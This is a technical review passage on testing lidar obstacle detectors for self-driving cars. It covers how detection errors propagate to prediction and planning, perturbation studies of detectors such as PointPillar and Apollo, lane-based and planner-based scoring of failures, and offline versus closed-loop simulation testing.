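In a system like Apollo, the detector's boxes pass through tracking and fusion to a prediction module, which estimates where each obstacle will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and speed, and the controller steers, accelerates and brakes. A detection error can shrink or grow at each step.

| Step | How it can absorb an error | How it can amplify an error |
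|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeps an object for a few frames after the detector loses it | Drops the object after too many misses and forgets its speed |
| Fusion | Keeps an object that another sensor still reports | Discards an object that only one sensor reports |
| Prediction | Uses several past positions, so one bad position counts for less | Turns a small jump in position into a false speed or direction |
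| Planning | Keeps a margin around obstacles and revises the plan often | Brakes for an obstacle that does not exist |
| Vehicle motion | Barely responds to a very brief command | Needs distance to stop, so a late command may come too late |

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 7 metres before braking and 16 metres while braking, so it stops with 7 metres to spare. At 50 km/h, 7 metres takes half a second, or five lidar sweeps, so the car would still just stop in time if the detection reached the planner five sweeps late. If the detection arrived ten sweeps late, the car would hit the pedestrian at 33 km/h.

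A misplaced box can cause harm by making an object's calculated speed wrong. If a detector produces ten boxes a second and the latest is 10 centimetres too far left, a program that uses the last two boxes will calculate a false sideways drift of 1 metre per second. Its prediction of the object's position three seconds ahead will be off by 3.1 metres, most of a lane's width. A program that uses the first and last of eight boxes will be off by only about half a metre. If all the boxes are 10 centimetres too far left, the calculated speed is correct and the prediction is off by 10 centimetres.

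### Small lidar errors and five detectors

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, followed errors from the lidar points to the predicted paths of other cars. This is the revised version, presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, of their study in which removing one or two points could hide an obstacle. Their tool, SORBET, makes changes that they base on lidar data sheets and on measurements of how paint colour affects the number of returns:

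- It moves points by up to 2 centimetres, either in the whole scan or only on labelled objects. In one variant, all the points on an object move in the same direction. The data sheets of three common lidars allow errors of 2 to 10 centimetres.
- It deletes one point in 10,000, to represent false readings.
- It deletes 60% of the points on each labelled object, roughly the effect of changing white paint to black, or adds 67%, roughly the effect of changing blue to white.
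- It moves the points on an object by an amount that depends on distance: 2.5 centimetres up to 30 metres away, 4 centimetres up to 60 metres and 8 centimetres beyond that.

They applied 15 such changes, one at a time, to 3,769 KITTI scans. The detectors were PointPillar, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN, TED and Apollo 5.5's segmentation network. The table shows the percentage change in the number of detected obstacles relative to the unaltered scans. Ranges cover the three random distributions from which SORBET drew the shifts.

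| Detector | Obstacles on unaltered scans | 2 cm, whole scan | 2 cm, objects only | 1 in 10,000 deleted | 60% deleted | 67% added | Distance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 13,296 | 6.0–9.6 | 0–3.2 | 0 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 13.7–17.5 | 0.2–10.8 | 0.1 | 23.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11,908 | 4.9–6.4 | 0–4.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| TED | 13,064 | 0–3.1 | 0–2.0 | 0 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
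| Apollo 5.5 | 9,777 | 6.4–6.8 | 3.8–4.0 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

The 2-centimetre columns are the best evidence of faults, because shifts that small are within the sensors' normal error. The largest losses are harder to blame on the detectors, since deleting 60% of an object's points is like moving it from 20 to 32 metres away.

TED was the most robust detector, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its use of depth information. In the first version of the paper, they also noted that TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and so less sensitive to small changes.

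They also report that shifting the points by 2 centimetres displaced the detected boxes by a median of five to eight times as much. But according to the first version by Pham and colleagues, these medians include only boxes that moved by more than 10 centimetres, so the medians had to be at least five times the shift. Most boxes moved less. With PointPillar, at most 5.3% moved by more than 10 centimetres when SORBET shifted points by up to 2 centimetres.

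### Apollo's own variation

The altered points can hardly explain some of the displacements in Apollo's results. When SORBET deleted one point in 10,000 from the labelled objects, which removes at most a point or two per scan, 12.5% of Apollo's boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres. When it shifted the points on every labelled object by up to 2 centimetres, the share was 13.0% to 13.2%, even though this altered hundreds of times as many points. None of PointPillar's boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres when SORBET deleted the points.

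This is probably because Apollo's output varies between runs on the same scan. When Pham and colleagues repeated runs, PointRCNN's output varied and PointPillar's did not, but they give no variation figure for Apollo. They do note that their Apollo results, like those for PointRCNN, are medians of five runs on identical input, which suggests that Apollo's output varied too.

If the 2.5% change in Apollo's count after the deletion came entirely from run-to-run variation, the 2-centimetre shifts on objects would explain only about 1.4 points of the 3.9-percentage-point change measured with them. Pham and colleagues attribute the 2.5% to Apollo's confidence threshold. The threshold can explain some lost obstacles, but not why so many of the remaining boxes moved. Comparing two of the five runs on unaltered scans would show how much of the change is run-to-run variation.

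### From displaced boxes to predicted paths

To find out how displaced boxes affect prediction, Pham and colleagues measured how far Apollo's boxes had moved for obstacles within 10 metres of the car. They added typical and extreme displacements from these measurements to the correct positions of other vehicles, either in every frame or in every third frame. In a third variant, they replaced the position in one frame with the position from the previous frame.

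They tested two prediction programs. They ran Trajectron++, a research model, on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, and Apollo's prediction module in the driving simulator LGSVL. The simulation had one ten-second scene, in which another car drives beside Apollo's in a parallel lane. The simulator supplied the other car's true position, so the added displacement was the only detection error.

Pham and colleagues concentrated on displaced boxes, whose effect on driving safety was less obvious than that of missed obstacles. They considered it clear that missed obstacles make driving less safe, and left them out of the experiment. The results therefore do not show what would happen if a car failed to detect a pedestrian, as Apollo's lidar subsystem did in 2018.

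A sideways error matters when it puts another car in the wrong lane. A car 1.73 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has (3.6 − 1.73) / 2 = 0.935 metres of space on each side, so Pham and colleagues treat a larger sideways deviation as likely to affect planning. For Trajectron++, the average deviations stayed below 0.16 metres. The table shows the most extreme 1% of cases. Each cell gives two sideways deviations in metres, first the average over the predicted path and then the deviation at its end.

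| Error added (sideways, lengthwise) | Trajectron++, every third frame | Apollo, every third frame | Apollo, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, 1 cm | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| 6 cm, 2 cm | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 1.14 |
| 3 cm, 9 cm | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.28 / 0.40 |
| 34 cm, 58 cm | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 | 0.31 / 0 |
| 5.90 m, 3.16 m | 7.04 / 8.63 | 2.69 / 3.50 | 0.01 / 0 |

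Intermittent position errors affected Trajectron++ more than constant ones, much as the calculation of false speeds suggests. An error of 5.90 metres in every frame moved its predicted path by 5.91 metres. The same error in every third frame made the other car appear to jump from side to side, and moved the end of the predicted path by 8.63 metres. In one such case, Trajectron++ predicted that a car in its lane would drive onto the pavement.

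Apollo's results make less sense. An error of 6 centimetres in every frame moved the end of the path by 1.14 metres, but an error of 5.90 metres in every frame did not move it. A prediction that starts 5.90 metres too far to one side should end up about that far off.

Random variation is again a likely cause. Pham and colleagues write that Apollo's predictions fluctuated considerably, so they simulated each case twenty times and averaged only the runs in which detections and predictions had similar timing. They also ran the scene twenty times without errors, but they list this case as zero because the other cases are measured against it. The spread among those twenty runs would show whether a deviation of 0.79 metres is unusual.

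For the same reason, the paper's headline figures need care. It reports that small errors can increase the average deviation by up to 17.3 times and the final deviation by up to 25.6 times. These factors match the third row of the table, where 0.52 / 0.03 is 17.3, but the calculation ignores the 9-centimetre lengthwise part of the added error. Measured against the whole displacement of about 9.5 centimetres, the factors are 5.5 and 8.1. The text also attributes the reported factors to errors in every frame, but they come from the row's figures for errors in every third frame.

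Repeating one old position had a larger effect. According to the first version of Pham and colleagues' paper, it made Trajectron++ deviate by an average of 1.82 metres in one direction and 0.97 metres in the other. This is the closest the experiment comes to simulating a missed detection, because a tracker that loses an object may keep using its last position. But nuScenes labels objects only twice a second, so the old position of a car travelling at 36 km/h is 5 metres behind its current one. At ten sweeps a second the gap would be 1 metre, and the effect would probably be smaller.

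Some of the errors made Apollo's car stop briefly and unnecessarily, but its planned path stayed the same, so the only effect was a delay. Pham and colleagues conclude that adverse effects are "not guaranteed", because the prediction and planning modules revise their decisions frequently and can correct a momentary error. That is reasonable for this scene, but driving beside another car in a parallel lane is undemanding. If a scene causes no collision in twenty runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and the result would be little evidence of how safely the car would handle a junction or a pedestrian crossing.

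### Counting only boxes that cross the lane line

Speth and colleagues judged each lidar detection by whether its error would put a road user in the wrong place relative to the lane the car is expected to follow, without simulating any driving. Their test oracles flag a box that shifts out of that lane, so the planner might not brake for an obstacle. They also flag a box that shifts into the lane from outside, so the car might brake for an obstacle that is not in its way.

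The oracle for boxes that leave the lane cut the roughly 48,000 failures found using IoU to 342. If a tester needed five minutes to inspect each failure, the longer list would take 4,000 hours and the shorter one 28.5. Speth and colleagues say the reduction lets testers examine every remaining failure by hand. Because the altered scans are based on defects that industry experts had described, a company can also explain in its safety documentation why it ran a given test.

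The two criteria disagree about common errors. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving ahead in the middle of the same 3.6-metre lane. If its box moves 40 centimetres to the side, the IoU is 1.4 / 2.2, or 0.64, which fails a cut-off of 0.7. The box is still well inside the lane, so the planner would brake for the car, and ignoring the failure seems right.

If the box moves 10 metres further away along the road instead, its IoU is 0 but it is still in the lane. The planner would still take the car into account but could begin braking too late. The lane criterion can also overlook a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who is outside the lane until they step into it. A tester could extend the criterion with a limit on lengthwise errors and a zone beside the lane for pedestrians. The list would then have more than 342 entries, though probably still far fewer than 48,000.

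### Scoring detections with a planner

Instead of writing rules about lanes, a tester can let a planner decide which errors matter. Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed this in 2020 with a score called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a planner on recorded driving to estimate how likely the car is to be at each position at several future moments. They then ran it twice for each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's objects. PKL measures how much the two estimates differ:

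PKL = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) × ln(pₜ(x) / qₜ(x))

Here pₜ(x) is the probability of being at position x at time t when the planner has the labelled objects, and qₜ(x) is the same probability when it has the detected ones. A score of 0 means the errors did not affect the plan.

In a simplified case, the planner considers one future moment, when the car has either stopped before a crossing or driven past it. With a labelled pedestrian at the crossing, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and driving past 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8, and PKL is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15. If the detector misses a car parked behind a barrier and the probabilities change only to 0.89 and 0.11, PKL is 0.0005. An AP score could penalise the two misses equally.

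As Philion and colleagues defined it, PKL needs labels, but a metamorphic version would not. The tester would run the planner on the detections from the source scan and from the follow-up scan, and report a violation if the plans differ by more than a set amount. Like other metamorphic tests, this one would miss any fault that appears in both sets of detections.

The score also depends on the planner. A planner that has learned to follow the car ahead and ignore pedestrians would give a missed pedestrian a PKL near 0. A planner that overreacts to every small shift would give harmless errors high scores. Two planners can therefore rank the same detectors differently, and a company would have to repeat the scoring whenever it changed its planner. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, examined whether PKL and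 another measure, the object criticality model (OCM), reflect safety. A direct check is to compare such scores with what happens when a car drives using the detections.

### Recorded data and simulated drives

A test on recorded data is offline, because the detector's output cannot change the next input. In an online or closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its decisions affect what its sensors record next.

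Fitash Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests in 2020, using neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Large errors in offline tests always led to serious safety violations in online tests, but online tests exposed many violations that offline tests missed. This is because small steering errors can add up in an online test until the car leaves its lane, while each frame in an offline test comes from a recording and doesn't depend on the network's earlier steering.

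This result may not carry over to detectors. A steering network's error turns the wheel directly, while a detector's error first passes through a tracker, a prediction module and a planner. An offline test can therefore make a detector look either worse or better than it would be in a car. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, shifts of 2 centimetres changed Apollo's obstacle count by several per cent, but displaced boxes only made its car stop briefly in the simulated scene.

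A closed-loop lidar test has to produce a new scan for every position the car reaches. *LiDARsim*, a simulator built from real recordings, does this with ray casting. In one test, a hidden vehicle moves into the car's lane. The developers created 110 versions of this test in different cities and traffic, varying the car's starting speed and the moment when the other vehicle moved. They judged a neural motion planner by whether it drove safely rather than by the accuracy of its detections. Varying the timing shows how much margin the planner has, which a single scene cannot show.

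*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* applies metamorphic relations to the car's driving. Its tool, CoCoMEGA, runs the driving system Interfuser in the simulator CARLA on a scene and a changed version of that scene, then compares the two drives. Example relations are that the car should slow down when fog or rain reduces visibility, and that its steering should stay consistent when the weather changes. A search algorithm looks for pairs of scenes that break a relation badly and differ from those it has already found.

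The tool flags behaviour that causes no collision in simulation, such as braking hard for a vehicle far ahead. On a busy road, another driver might run into the back of the car. Experts who assessed the violations judged that most were real safety risks. This is good evidence that collisions alone are too narrow a criterion. It is weaker evidence about detectors, because the violations are changes in driving, and a change in a detector's boxes may not affect how the car drives.

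In *Simulation Based Perception Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Nanyang Technological University, Yang (2022) studied which perception errors can cause collisions. Yang drove Apollo 6.0 through scenes in the LGSVL simulator, including junctions, and compared random scenes with scenes chosen by a genetic algorithm. Yang also compared seven types of perception error in drives that ended in a collision with those in normal drives, and tested Apollo on unusual objects, such as pedestrians scaled to half their size.

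Such a comparison can identify suspicious errors but does not prove that they caused the collisions. A scene in which vehicles cut in at short range is hard for both the detector and the planner, so detection errors and collisions could occur together even if the planner was at fault. A tester can check whether perception was at fault by rerunning each collision scenario with the simulator's true obstacle positions, as Pham and colleagues did for Apollo's prediction module. If the collisions stop, perception was the cause. Because simulated drives vary, the tester needs several runs with the detector's output and several with the true positions. *MoDitector* (2025) directs its tests at individual modules, so a tester can trace an unsafe drive to the module responsible.

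All of this relies on the simulator. *Metamorphic testing of Advanced Driver-Assistance System (ADAS) simulation platforms* warns that a faulty platform may produce incorrect and therefore useless results, and it applies metamorphic testing to the platforms themselves, using lane-keeping systems as case studies. Simulated images and scans are another weakness when testing detectors, because an error on a simulated pedestrian may not occur with a real one. The tests that repeated FADE's simulated failures on a real vehicle are among the few that address this directly.

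### Whether every violation needs fixing

Some testers treat any violation as a defect to fix, provided the relation is fair. Their best argument is that nobody can simulate more than a tiny share of the situations a car will meet. A detector that drops a pedestrian when a few distant points change has a weakness, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the traffic. The next version of the planner might also leave smaller margins, or another company might use the detector in a car without a second sensor.

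Offline tests are also fast. At the speeds Pham and colleagues report, PointPillar would process all 15 altered versions of their 3,769 scans in about 28 minutes, and Apollo would take about seven hours. In contrast, their single ten-second driving scene needed twenty runs for every displacement to produce stable averages. A developer who waits for a violation to cause a simulated collision will therefore test far fewer inputs.

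One argument for counting only violations that change the driving is that retraining to fix violations may help little and can make a detector worse at its ordinary job. Pham and colleagues retrained three detectors with scans in which two thirds of the data had small errors. For 2-centimetre shifts across the whole scan, retraining reduced the change in the number of detected obstacles by only 0.8% to 10.6% of its previous size. The largest reduction was for Voxel R-CNN, from 6.4% to about 5.7%. After retraining with scans that lacked 60% of each object's points, the detectors found 4.4% to 5.1% fewer obstacles on the original scans.

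Inspecting harmless violations also takes time away from dangerous ones. A developer with 48,000 failures will inspect only some of them, and without a ranking by risk could easily miss the 342 that Speth and colleagues picked out. The way driving systems work also supports the reply, since a planner that leaves a margin for errors of 10 centimetres can work with a detector that makes them.

The disagreement depends largely on how many dangerous failures a filter discards, which a tester can estimate. The lane criterion selected 342 failures and discarded about 47,700. The tester could draw 300 of the discarded failures at random and recreate each in a closed-loop simulation, with and without the detection error. If none of the 300 made the driving unsafe, the dangerous share of the discarded failures would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 47,700 is 477, so the number of dangerous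 failures discarded could still exceed the 342 kept. Showing that fewer than 34 of the discarded failures are dangerous, a tenth of the number kept, would take a sample of more than 4,000 without a single unsafe drive.
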